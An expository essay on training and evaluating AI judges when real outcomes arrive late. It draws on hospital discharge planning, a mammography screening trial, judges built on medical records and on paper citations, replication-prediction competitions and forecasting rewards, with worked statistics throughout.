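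These figures also assume that patients are independent. Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results, so if the hospital assigned whole clinics to one kind of plan, each patient would add less information. The sample would then have to be 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 100 patients per clinic and a correlation of just 0.01, the factor is 1.99, and the required sample rises from 10,800 to about 21,500.

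At 400 discharges a month, even the smaller trial (21,600 patients in all) would take four and a half years to fill, and the 30-day delay would add only a month. The main limit for such a hospital is how few deaths occur, so getting each result sooner would hardly help. A developer whose system served 500 such hospitals would have enough patients in under four days, and nearly all of its waiting would be the 30 days. Wide deployment can therefore remove the limit set by rare events, though not the delay. This favours the hopeful reading, at least for developers with that many users and access to their records.

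Rare events also limit recalibration. Among 200 plans with similar scores, a 2% death rate means about four deaths, and the 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 0.5% to 5%. A recalibration map fitted to such data could hardly distinguish safe plans from dangerous ones.

In breast screening, the outcomes are rare and arrive late. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in The Lancet in 2026, reports the main result of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomized 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning a cancer that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with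 a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it did. It could not show that AI-supported screening was better, because only about 175 interval cancers occurred among all the women in the trial. By the formula above, confirming a difference as small as the one observed would take roughly 590,000 women per group, about 11 times as many as MASAI had.

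### By the time results arrive, the model has changed

Suppose the outcome takes two years and the developer releases a new model every six months. When the first results for model 1 come in, the hospital is starting to use model 5. The newest labels will always be for a model four generations old, no matter how many patients there are.

Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, showed why this is worse than delay alone. If a learner relies only on late outcomes, it can pay for the delay again after every change. In the worst case its regret is at least of the order of

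√(K(Γ + 1)T) + (Γ + 1)D

up to a ceiling of T, where Γ is the number of changes and D is the delay. Over eight years the hospital would use 16 models, so the second term is 16 × 24 = 384 months, when only 96 months are available. The bound has reached its ceiling, which means that the learner may go on making mistakes at the same rate throughout. But the worst case assumes that nothing learned about one model applies to the next, and that is what the hopeful and sceptical readings disagree about. It has to be measured.

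*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how late labels affect image classifiers. In the largest test, a classifier saw 39 million photographs in date order and had to work out where each one was taken. It was right 20.2% of the time with immediate labels and 11.7% of the time when labels came 100 steps late. About half of that loss appeared with a delay of only ten steps. Some of the loss may be specific to photographs, since pictures of the same place tend to arrive in bursts and a classifier with fresh labels can exploit that.

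Extra computing power recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Csaba and colleagues tried 12 existing methods for learning from the new, unlabelled photographs, and none did better than training on the old labels with the same amount of computing. Training mainly on old labelled images that resembled the newest unlabelled ones did help. It recovered 16% to 33% of the lost accuracy on the large set and 87% to 100% on a set of landmarks, but almost nothing on portraits from school yearbooks. Men's appearance changed sharply in the 1970s, and the older portraits were of little use for learning the new look.

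A hospital could do the same by giving more weight to old plans that resemble the new model's. This would help little with a plan unlike any that its earlier patients had followed.

The most direct evidence about judges themselves comes from Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair, using older, weaker models' answers to difficult mathematics problems. They then tested the judges on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50% of the problems, compared with 17% to 26% for the older models. All nine judges, which covered three base models and three training methods, were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

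Part of such a drop could arise because better models make subtler mistakes, so Singh and colleagues also trained judges on the newer answers and compared the two sets of judges on the same test. The newly trained judges did better in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Developers could get most of this benefit by giving the old judges further training on newer answers. Singh and colleagues tried this with three judges, and complete retraining was better by 3.3 points for one of them and by less than a point for the other two. New questions often reduced accuracy more than new models did, with accuracy up to 10.2 points lower on questions that were not in the training data. In a hospital, the equivalent of a new question would be a new kind of patient.

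A loss of a few points is far from the worst case in the theory, and it suggests that much of what a judge learns carries over. But the older and newer models in this study were less than a year apart, typically one generation, so we don't know how large the loss would be after four generations. The remedy was also unusually easy, because mathematics problems have an answer key and Singh and colleagues could label the newer models' answers immediately. A hospital that has to wait two years for an outcome would be retraining its judge for model 5 on the results of model 1.

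### Putting an early outcome in between

If a two-year outcome is too slow, the hospital could check its judge against how patients are doing after a week, and use a surrogate index to predict the two-year outcome from that.

Esposito and colleagues studied when early results help a learner that must wait for final ones. If the link between early and final results is stable, the learner can stop waiting once it has seen enough patients with a given early result, and use their average final outcome instead. Its regret then grows roughly as √((K + min(S, d))T), where S is the number of possible early results. With K = 2 templates, S = 4 possible early results and a delay of d = 300 patients, using early results reduces the factor √(2 + 300) = 17.4 to √(2 + 4) = 2.4.

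The early result remains useful however often each template's effect on it changes, as long as the link between the early result and the late outcome is stable. A stable link would therefore solve much of the turnover problem, since the hospital would wait out the delay once instead of with every new model. If the link can change arbitrarily, the early result gives no improvement in the worst case.

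Vernade and colleagues simulated a less extreme failure, in which the early result was uninformative in some cases and the final reward depended directly on the option chosen. When this happened in 10% of cases, their algorithm did about as well as one that ignored early results. When it happened in 30% of cases and the direct effects favoured a different option, their algorithm settled on the wrong option, while the one that ignored early results found the right one.

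In breast screening, a software upgrade scored better on early results but not on late ones. MASAI tested version 1.7 of the Transpara program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with the newer 2.1 on past mammograms. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was 44.5%, against 45.0% for the old version. Doctors know within weeks which cancers screening has found, but anyone who judged the upgrade by those cancers would have expected an improvement in the two-year outcome, and there was none. Some interval cancers may have been invisible on the mammogram, and no version could have flagged those.

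The researchers could at least run the new version on old mammograms, because the software doesn't change what an X-ray shows. But a new discharge planner writes different plans, which no past patient has followed.

In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) of Spotify examine the use of language models in place of people in product experiments. To predict a long-term effect this way, a company needs the model's output to be a good surrogate for people's short-term behaviour, and that behaviour to be a good surrogate for the long-term result. The assumptions behind the surrogate index must then hold at both steps. Persson and colleagues call this a "compounded set of surrogate assumptions" and consider it harder to justify than the usual set.

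Even the first step can lose much of a real effect. Persson and colleagues took 417 headline experiments from the website Upworthy and asked GPT-4o mini to predict how often people would click, which is about as immediate as human outcomes get. Phrasing a headline as a question reduced the real click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The raw predictions showed 39% of that effect. After flexible recalibration on human data, they showed 62% to 68%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

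A little arithmetic shows how the losses build up. Put the judge's score, the early outcome and the late outcome on the same scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.7 with the early outcome, and the early outcome has a correlation of 0.6 with the late one:

early = 0.7 × score + e

late = 0.6 × early + u

Here e and u stand for everything else that affects the two outcomes. If the late outcome depends on the score only through the early one, u is unrelated to the score. Substituting the first line into the second then gives a correlation between score and late outcome of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Under the ρ² rule for prediction-powered inference, such a judge would cut the number of late outcomes a hospital needs by about 18%, compared with 49% for early outcomes.

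If u is related to the score, the correlation is no longer 0.42 and, given the two links, could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.99. It could be negative if, for instance, the judge favoured plans that stop a drug which makes patients dizzy but protects their hearts. Those patients would feel better after a week, but more of them might die within two years.

The hospital can test for this in its old records, but only for the kinds of plan it has already used. Persson and colleagues likewise note that the surrogacy assumption can pass their test on past treatments and still fail for a new one. The hospital has to follow model 5's patients for two years to find out whether the early outcome still predicts the late one for them, and by then it will be using model 9.

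## Judges built from archived cases whose outcome is already known

Following model 5's patients takes two years, but a hospital's archive has many patient records that already cover two years. Developers can give the AI system only the part of an old record before a chosen date. The system writes a plan as if it were working on that date, and a judge that can read the rest of the record scores the plan immediately.

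Suppose the woman with heart failure left hospital five years ago. The system gets her record up to the morning of 1 March and drafts a discharge plan. The judge also gets the record of her return on 13 March with fluid on her lungs, so it can check the plan for steps that might have prevented this. The hospital doesn't have to wait 30 days for the outcome, and it can do the same with every other patient in its archive.

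How much these judges learn about outcomes depends on what their builders use from the hidden part of each record. A medical project relied mainly on what doctors did next, while a project on scientific papers used citation counts.

### Rubrics written from a patient's future

In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) split admissions from MIMIC-IV, a large database of de-identified hospital records, into a visible part and a hidden part. They chose each cut at random, with about two thirds falling in the middle third of an admission's events. They also removed diagnosis codes from the visible part, since a code could reveal the answer.

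Nagar and colleagues use Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, as what they call the Grounded Judge. It reads the whole admission and, for each cut, writes four questions about the patient at that moment, each with a reference answer. The questions cover diagnosis, treatment, procedures and how to act under uncertainty. A doctor who knew only what happened before the cut should be able to answer each question, and at least one later event has to support each reference answer.

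The judge then writes a rubric for each question. Each criterion is worth −10 to +10 points, with negative points for unsafe or distracting behaviour. The criteria are not supposed to mention hidden events, because the system answering the question can't know about them. Nagar and colleagues found a few criteria that quoted a later event anyway, and these could penalise a sensible answer for failing to predict it.

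In a separate step, the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is

r = (total points of the criteria met) / (total of the positive points)

and a negative result counts as 0. Unlike the formula that Gunjal and colleagues used, this one lets a harmful statement cancel out good ones.

In one published case, a woman is urgently admitted to the labour ward with a haemoglobin of 11.7 g/dL, slightly below the normal range of 12 to 16. The judge's question is which medicines to start to manage possible complications and help her recover after the birth. The reference answer lists oxytocin (which reduces bleeding after birth), iron tablets, intravenous fluid and a painkiller that is safe during breastfeeding. The hidden events supporting this answer are the prescriptions her doctors entered the next morning.

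The trained model recommended all four, plus antibiotics if doctors confirmed sepsis. Its answer met the nine criteria with positive points, which add up to 70. It also met the tenth, which subtracted 5 points if the answer gave a suitable dose or route for each drug, so it scored 65/70, or 0.93. Giving a suitable dose or route is good practice, so the judge had apparently given this criterion the wrong sign.

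Whether the woman bled heavily, or whether her haemoglobin recovered, had no effect on the score.

### What the training achieved

To train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, Nagar and colleagues had it write eight answers to each question. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which favours the better answers in each group, as Gunjal and colleagues' training did. It weights each answer by its advantage:

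advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the eight answers average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, an answer that scores 0.93 has an advantage of 2.6. The model learns from this number and from small rewards for correct formatting. Its input never includes the hidden events, the reference answer or the rubric.

Nagar and colleagues then merged the trained model with the original. They kept about 15% of the weight changes from training, favouring the largest, and added them to the original weights. They tested the result, CLR-voyance-8B, on 7,927 admissions held out of training.

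| Model | Average rubric score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 75.28% |
| Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 77.95% |
| CLR-voyance-8B (after merging) | 84.91% |
| GPT-5 | 77.83% |

Merging added 7 of the 9.6 points without using any more patient records. Nagar and colleagues think it restored some of the original model's vocabulary that training had weakened, such as the names of drugs and parts of the body.

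CLR-voyance-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, beat GPT-5 on hospital cases, but the comparison favoured it. The same judge wrote the rubrics and graded the answers in both training and testing, so CLR-voyance-8B had been trained to satisfy that judge and GPT-5 had not. CLR-voyance-8B's answers were also much longer, at about 8,300 characters against 3,000, and its largest lead, 21 points, was on criteria about completeness. Most criteria check whether an answer includes something, so a long answer has more chances to earn points and few ways to lose them. Only about 3% of the criteria in the sample that physicians later reviewed carried negative points.

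The gains were smaller on tests from outside the archive. On HealthBench, which has its own rubrics and grader, the score rose from 0.364 to 0.415. Scores on four other medical tests rose by 1 to 5 points, but each test had only 200 questions, so any one of these gains could be due to chance.

Four physicians compared answers from CLR-voyance-8B and other models without knowing which model wrote each one. Two orthopaedic surgeons reviewing spine cases preferred CLR-voyance-8B to GPT-5 86% of the time. Two family doctors reviewing cases involving obesity preferred it 48% of the time, with a 95% interval of 41% to 55%. Length probably explains much of this difference. When the surgeons chose the same answer, they chose the longer one 98.7% of the time, and their median decision took between 13 and 19 seconds. One surgeon wanted exhaustive lists because "missing something is medical negligence",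 while one family doctor wanted the main answer first and fewer tests.

The physicians also graded CLR-voyance-8B's answers against the rubrics, with the reference answer on screen. The judge's agreement with them was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Physicians in the same specialty agreed with each other at 0.70, so the judge falls short of the common standard for such checks.

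A public hospital has used CLR-voyance-8B for more than six months to draft the parts of patient notes that need clinical reasoning, such as the assessment and the plan. It helps draft thousands of notes a day, and clinicians accept or edit each draft before saving it. Nagar and colleagues report 1.03 trillion tokens processed but no patient outcomes.

### Later care is not the same as an outcome

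Nagar and colleagues describe their reward as "anchored in true causal outcomes". In their instructions to the physicians, they described the hidden future more exactly, as a "ground truth of actions taken to ensure a successful discharge". By that description, the judge mostly rewards agreement with what the hospital team did next.

The published cases fit the second description better. For three of the four, Nagar and colleagues name the later event that supports the reference answer. These events are the labour ward's prescriptions, the team's order for a blood test for heart damage, and a discharge from an observation unit. Only the discharge is a result of care.

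CLR-voyance-8B's lead over GPT-5 was largest on procedures (8.0 points) and uncertainty (7.6), and smallest on diagnosis (2.7). Nagar and colleagues explain that the right answers about procedures and uncertainty depend most directly on what happened next, including which procedure the team chose. The model may therefore have improved most where the reward came closest to rewarding imitation of the team.

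Later care still contains some information about outcomes, because a team that has watched a patient for another two days knows things that no expert could know at the cut. If the doctors stopped a drug because the patient's kidneys were failing, the judge can reward an answer that warned about the kidneys. This works better for diagnosis than for treatment, because a patient has the same disease whatever the model recommends, while the doctors' choice of treatment is often only one of several reasonable ones.

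Nagar and colleagues also left out every admission followed by readmission or death within two years, because they wanted the hidden future to show good care "rather than a record of downstream harm". Their data would therefore exclude the woman with heart failure and anyone else whose plan failed in the way her doctors most want to prevent.

To see what this filter removes, suppose a hospital discharged 400 patients with heart failure and told 100 of them to weigh themselves daily.

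| Discharge plan | Patients | Alive and not readmitted after two years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily weighing | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| No weighing | 300 | 180 | 60% |

The filter keeps 260 records, all successes. In 180 of these (69%), the doctors did not order weighing, so most of the rubrics would probably have no criterion for it. The evidence in favour of weighing is in the 140 records the filter discarded.

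Keeping the failures would help, but a judge trained on the full records could still learn to reward a useless instruction if doctors had given it mostly to healthier people. Suppose half of the 400 patients were frail, and doctors ordered weighing for 20 of the frail patients and 80 of the others. If 40% of frail patients and 90% of the others do well whatever their plan, weighing makes no difference, but the results are exactly those in the table.

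The hospital needs to know how each patient would have fared under the other plan. Statisticians call this a counterfactual, and no record contains it. They can estimate it for groups by comparing frail patients on one plan with frail patients on the other. This works only if the hospital recorded everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the result, and if some patients of each kind received each plan. If an AI system proposes a plan that no doctor has ever written, statisticians can't make this comparison because no patient has followed the plan.

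Nagar and colleagues acknowledge that later care is the only ground truth available for a single patient. But their stated limitations include the small number of specialties and the effect of answer length, not untried treatments or the admissions they left out. Their judge rewards agreement with care that was followed by no recorded harm. That may be a sensible target for a model that drafts notes, but it provides little evidence about which treatments work.

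### A judge trained on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge, SciJudge, to predict which of two papers other researchers had cited more. Neither the judge nor its developers determined that result. Each pair includes the less-cited paper, so the archive contains failures as well as successes.

The dataset pairs papers from the same subfield and period, drawn from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. It includes a pair only if one paper has at least eight more citations than the other and the gap is at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics. The judge reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, reasons in writing and picks a paper. Training used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one.

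In the tests, Tong and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted the judge as correct only if it chose the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Qwen3-30B before training | SciJudge-30B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs of papers kept out of training | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| 904 pairs of papers published in 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| 611 pairs, compared by peer reviewers' scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
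| 599 pairs, compared by online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test. The difference from SciJudge's 82.7% could be due to chance, so large models may already have much of the ability that the training provides.

The judge also improved on fields it had not trained on. When Tong and colleagues trained a version only on computer science papers, its accuracy rose from 64% to 71% on physics and from 80% to 83% on mathematics. To test whether the judge was merely recognising popular topics, they matched 245 pairs closely by topic, and another 541 by author, subfield and publication date. The gains from training were still between 8 and 12 points.

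These results show that a judge trained on late outcomes can predict the same kind of outcome for later papers, at least one year ahead. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations over all future years, but they counted the 2025 papers' citations in July 2026, when the papers were between 7 and 19 months old. They acknowledge that some important papers get few citations at first. Such papers would count as losers in this test.

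Citations measure how much other researchers use or discuss a paper, which is related to its quality but not the same thing. A paper can collect citations because its dataset is convenient, its topic is fashionable, or its claims are wrong and many people want to correct them. SciJudge predicted online attention at least as well as it predicted citations, which suggests it partly learned what makes a paper noticeable. None of the tests checked whether a paper's findings were true.

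### Using the judge to reward new ideas

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of SciJudge, with 4 billion parameters, to train a model that proposes research ideas. The model reads a paper and writes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares every pair of them. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

rᵢ = wins / (G − 1)

for a group of G ideas. With four ideas, one that beats the other three earns 1, and one that beats a single rival earns 0.33.

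A panel of three large language models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the figure was still 73.0%. An even split would be 50%, so nearly three quarters of the improvement came without any citation data. On papers published after the training period, the figures were 83.0% and 70.5%, so the citation data accounted for a somewhat larger share of the improvement.

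The experiment shows that a citation-trained judge can change which ideas a model proposes, and that other language models favor the new ideas. It can't show that these ideas would have more impact because, as Tong and colleagues note, nobody has carried them out, so they have no citations to count.

Other researchers have already used SciJudge-30B to measure impact. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write long-term research proposals and used the judge to compare these with reference proposals. An AI model had written the references from material about real funded projects, including their later results. Proposals from the 14-billion-parameter model won 1% of comparisons before training and 33% after.

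Kargupta and colleagues checked SciJudge by asking two experts to compare some of the proposals. SciJudge agreed with the experts 76.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 80.0% of the time. This tested SciJudge against expert opinion rather than new citations. SciJudge had learned from abstracts of finished papers, which are a different kind of text from proposals for several years of work. A transport audit would need citation counts for projects that grew out of such proposals, which would take years to collect.

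### What an archive leaves out

An archived case is useful because its outcome is already known, but this also means that an AI model's training data may include the outcome. A model trained on text about which papers became famous can predict their citations without judging the papers themselves. Developers who train forecasting models on past events face the same problem.

Tong and colleagues checked for this by testing only on papers that appeared after the release of their base models. The gains remained, so memory of those papers can't explain them. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, ran a similar check on AI-written research proposals. They gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared the proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than the later models, which might have seen the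 papers, so there was no sign that memory had helped.

Medical records are harder to check. In 14 cases, the family doctors in Nagar and colleagues' study found that CLR-voyance-8B had described a 45-year-old man's heart attack when the case was about someone else, including women of 70 and 74. Nagar and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-8B had memorised a single case before they began training it. This shows that a memorised patient can appear in an answer about another patient, but it isn't evidence that Qwen3-8B had memorised any MIMIC-IV outcomes.

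The surest protection is to use cases that are newer than the model, but then developers have to wait for the outcomes. Zhong and colleagues plan to keep moving their cutoff forward and scoring today's proposals against future papers, so they can't finish each new test until those papers are published.

Archives also lag behind current practice. Nagar and colleagues' filter requires knowing that a patient avoided readmission and death for two years after discharge, so a judge built with it cannot draw on care from the past two years. If doctors began using a better heart failure drug last year, no rubric could yet give points for it based on how patients on it had fared. An AI system that recommended the new drug might even score lower than one that recommended the old one.

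The largest gap in these archives is the outcomes of choices that only an AI system would make. Archives record outcomes only for the treatments that doctors chose and the ideas that researchers pursued, a problem known as selective labels. A hospital that follows a model's plan learns how that one plan turned out, but an archive contains that outcome only if the plan matches what the doctors did.

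Zhong and colleagues tested whether unusual AI proposals were missed opportunities or just weaker ideas. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models' ideas matched human ones about 18% as often as the human papers matched each other. Experts then rated a sample without knowing which texts came from AI, and gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals that resembled no human paper. This supports using later human work as a standard, at least for the models tested. But the ratings are again opinions about ideas that nobody has tried, and the standard will become less useful if AI systems start having good ideas that people would not have had.

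The hospital that uses CLR-voyance-8B could start to fill this gap. After six months, 30-day results should be available for most of the patients whose notes the model helped write. If the hospital had stored each draft alongside the clinician's final version, it could look for patients whose doctors had accepted an unusual suggestion and see how those patients fared. It would have to account for doctors accepting suggestions more readily for some patients than others, and for the AI's advice having altered the records.

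## Predictions scored after the event in replication studies and forecasting

An AI model's training data may already include the outcome of an archived case. Researchers can rule this out by collecting predictions before they collect the outcomes. The largest project of this kind tested whether people and machines could predict which published findings would replicate, meaning that researchers would get the same result in new data.

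### SCORE had thousands of claims and few outcomes

SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) began in 2019 with funding from DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, and published its main results in 2026. The New York Times (2026) reported that its originator wanted a kind of credit score for science, so that people could quickly see which findings were solid enough to base a policy on. Running a study again gives a better answer than such a score but takes much more time and money.

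SCORE's researchers assessed claims from 3,900 social-science papers but tried to replicate only 164 of the papers, about 4%, according to *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) by the Center for Open Science, the US nonprofit that coordinated the replications. By the usual criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49% succeeded.

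Three teams had few replication outcomes to learn from, so they built machine judges to predict what experts would say about each claim. In one system, Synthetic Markets, software agents traded contracts on whether a claim would replicate. The other two, MACROSCORE and A+, used methods such as scoring measurable features of a paper and analysing the structure of its argument. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three systems matched the distribution of expert judgments modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from those that did not.

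Human experts could tell, to some extent, which claims would replicate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares the forecasts of two groups of people with the results of 37 replications. One group traded in prediction markets, and the other discussed the claims before rating them. Both had a ROC-AUC of 0.76. ROC-AUC measures discrimination, the chance that a claim that replicated had a higher score than one that failed, and guessing gives 0.5. With only 37 replications, the 95% interval for such a figure runs from about 0.60 to 0.92. The New York Times reported that experts were right about three quarters of the time on a larger set of 132 replications.

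An AI judge's scores can correlate with these experts' scores and still barely predict the outcome. The experts' AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.45 between score and outcome. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the experts' scores and no other connection with the outcome. Their correlation with the outcome is then 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135, or an AUC of about 0.58. Even with 132 replications, the margin of error is about ±0.1, too wide to distinguish the judge's performance from guesswork.

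The obvious remedy is to train on outcomes instead of opinions. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, did this with a successor to Synthetic Markets, using 402 replication outcomes from SCORE and five earlier projects. Of these, 252 came from psychology and 99 from economics, but only six from political science and five from education. Each software agent starts from one training paper and bets on new papers that resemble it, as measured by 41 features such as sample statistics and the authors' records. If the training paper replicated, the agent buys "will replicate" contracts, and if not, it buys the opposite. The closing price serves as the estimated probability of replication.

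Chakravorti and colleagues tested the market on 30 further SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. According to a review posted on PREreview, a site for comments on unpublished papers, the agents' final prices all fell between about 0.62 and 0.76, so they predicted that all 30 claims would replicate. Small differences in price might still have ranked the claims usefully, but they would have been little help to a funder deciding which findings to doubt. Markets that mixed the agents with human traders did at least as well as the agents alone in most fields, though not in marketing or education.

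### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a public competition. Teams received past replication outcomes for training, scored a new set of claims, and learned how they had done. The Center then released the outcomes so that teams could retrain their systems for the next round.

In the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, teams had to state the probability, from 0 to 1, that each claim would replicate. They saw information about the article, the specific result under test and, when available, its effect size and p-value. One claim was that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time (p = 0.006). Under the rules, teams received an initial 300 outcomes for training, and each team could submit up to three sets of scores, of which only the best counted.

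| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for scores | October 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Source of the outcomes | SCORE | SCORE | Replicability Project: Health Behavior |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Median ROC-AUC | 0.53 | 0.66 | not given |
| Median accuracy | 51% | 63% | not given |
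| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-scored and bottom-scored fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), every team in round 1 did worse than a constant prediction of 50%, which earns a Brier score of 0.25. The teams did better than random numbers, which would average 0.33. About half the claims replicated whether the teams had given them high or low scores, so confident predictions only added to the error.

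Predictions were much better in Round 2, where the best entry from each of the 15 teams scored below 0.25. A preprint on the two rounds, also called *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, gives a slightly lower count of "nearly all" models. Discrimination and calibration both improved. Of the claims in the top fifth of scores, 78% replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom fifth.

The Center for Open Science will not consider automated prediction a workable way to evaluate research until models consistently score below 0.20. By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with round 2's median AUC of 0.66 would score about 0.23. Even with perfect calibration, reaching 0.20 would require an AUC of about 0.76, the level that SCORE's human forecasters reached. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center, told The New York Times after round 2 that AI was picking up some signal but would have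 to become much more accurate to be used alone.

### When the share of successes changes

In round 3, seven of the 15 teams fell behind the constant prediction. The Center for Open Science examined why by splitting the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how far the replication rate differs between high-scoring and low-scoring claims. Uncertainty equals r(1 − r), where r is the base rate, the share of claims that replicated. Uncertainty was almost the same in all three rounds, so the task had not become harder in that sense. Resolution fell somewhat, and the Center thinks weaker calibration may have mattered more.

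One possible cause is a change in the base rate. The teams had trained on outcomes from the first two rounds, where 52% and 55% of claims replicated, but only 46% did in round 3. The Center suggests that predictions may have been anchored to a rate about ten percentage points too high.

A developer who knows the new base rate can correct for it without any retraining, provided that the model separates good claims from bad ones as well as before. The correction multiplies the odds of each prediction by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old:

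new odds = old odds × [r₂ / (1 − r₂)] / [r₁ / (1 − r₁)]

Suppose r₁ = 55% of the claims in a model's training data replicated, and the model gives a new claim a 70% chance of replicating. Its odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. If only r₂ = 46% of the new claims replicate, the corrected odds are 1.63, or a 62% chance.

But the base rate of the new claims can be estimated only after outcomes arrive, and a good estimate needs many of them. Even with all 41 outcomes, the 95% interval for round 3's base rate runs from about 31% to 62%. That range includes the average of the first two rounds, so the apparent fall could be due to chance.

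Anchoring also explains only part of the decline. If a forecaster's predictions are right on average, raising them all by δ raises its Brier score by δ², so a shift of ten points adds 0.01. The first two rounds together had a base rate of about 53.5%, so the teams' predictions may have been only seven or eight points too high, which would add about 0.006. This could push a team from just below 0.25 to just above it, but it can't account for several much worse scores in round 3. In the highest confidence bands, far fewer claims replicated than the teams had predicted, which points to overconfidence about particular claims as well as a wrong average.

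The small number of claims would have caused some of the failures by itself. A forecaster that always says 60% or 40% and favors the correct outcome 60% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.24. It would still score worse than 0.25 about one time in four with 41 claims, and about one time in eight with 130.

### How much of the gain came from the new outcomes?

The Center released 132 outcomes between the first two rounds, and the predictions improved. Several other things changed at the same time, so the improvement may not be due to the released outcomes.

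Eight of the ten original teams returned for round 2, and seven new ones joined. All eight returning teams beat 0.25, which none of them had done in round 1, so better entrants can't fully explain the improvement. The returning teams were free to adopt new methods or newer language models between rounds, and the Center had planned to add other training cases during the year.

The teams had also learned that their round 1 predictions were worse than a constant 50%. A team could have responded by moving all its scores closer to 50%, with no better idea of which claims would replicate. This would have improved its Brier score but not its AUC, which depends only on the order of the claims. Such an adjustment therefore can't explain the rise in the median AUC from 0.53 to 0.66.

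Part of the rise might be luck. With 130 claims, the margin of error for an AUC of 0.66 is about 0.09. Averaging over 15 teams doesn't remove this error, because all the teams scored the same claims. If round 2 happened to include more claims that were easy to classify, every team would have benefited.

The best reason to credit the new outcomes is that they closely resembled the next test. The initial training cases came from earlier replication projects, while the 132 new ones came from the same programme as round 2's claims and covered the same kinds of papers. Round 3 fits this explanation, since its claims came from a different project and many teams did badly even though they could train on the outcomes of both earlier rounds. But six of the 15 teams in round 3 were new to the competition, so even this comparison is confounded by the change in teams.

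A team could settle much of the question by training two otherwise identical models, one with the 132 outcomes and one without, and comparing them on round 2's claims. The released outcomes probably helped, but without such a test we can't say how much of the improvement they caused.

Teams had about six weeks to retrain between the release of outcomes in November and the January deadline. But those outcomes came from replications that SCORE had already carried out and not yet published, a stock that had taken years to build. SCORE's results became public on 1 April 2026, three weeks before round 3 opened, so they could no longer serve as a hidden test set. The next project supplied less than a third as many claims. This supports the sceptical reading, at least for replication studies, because teams can retrain in weeks only while a supply of finished experiments lasts.

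### Rewarding forecasters when events resolve

World events supply many more outcomes. Elections take place, companies report earnings, and newspapers record the results. Developers can therefore reward a forecasting model based on how its forecast compares with what happened, without needing a judge to estimate whether the forecast was good.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about past events. For each question, they gave the model only news published by a chosen date. The model reasoned in writing and stated a probability. A second language model, the resolver, used later news to determine whether the event had occurred. It never saw the forecasts, so unlike a learned judge, it did not evaluate them. Turtel and colleagues discarded questions that the resolver could not answer confidently.

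The reward was the log score:

reward = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. This rule makes honesty the best policy. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. A model that says 70% earns −0.61 on average, while one that says 90% earns −0.76, because it pays heavily on the occasions when the event doesn't happen.

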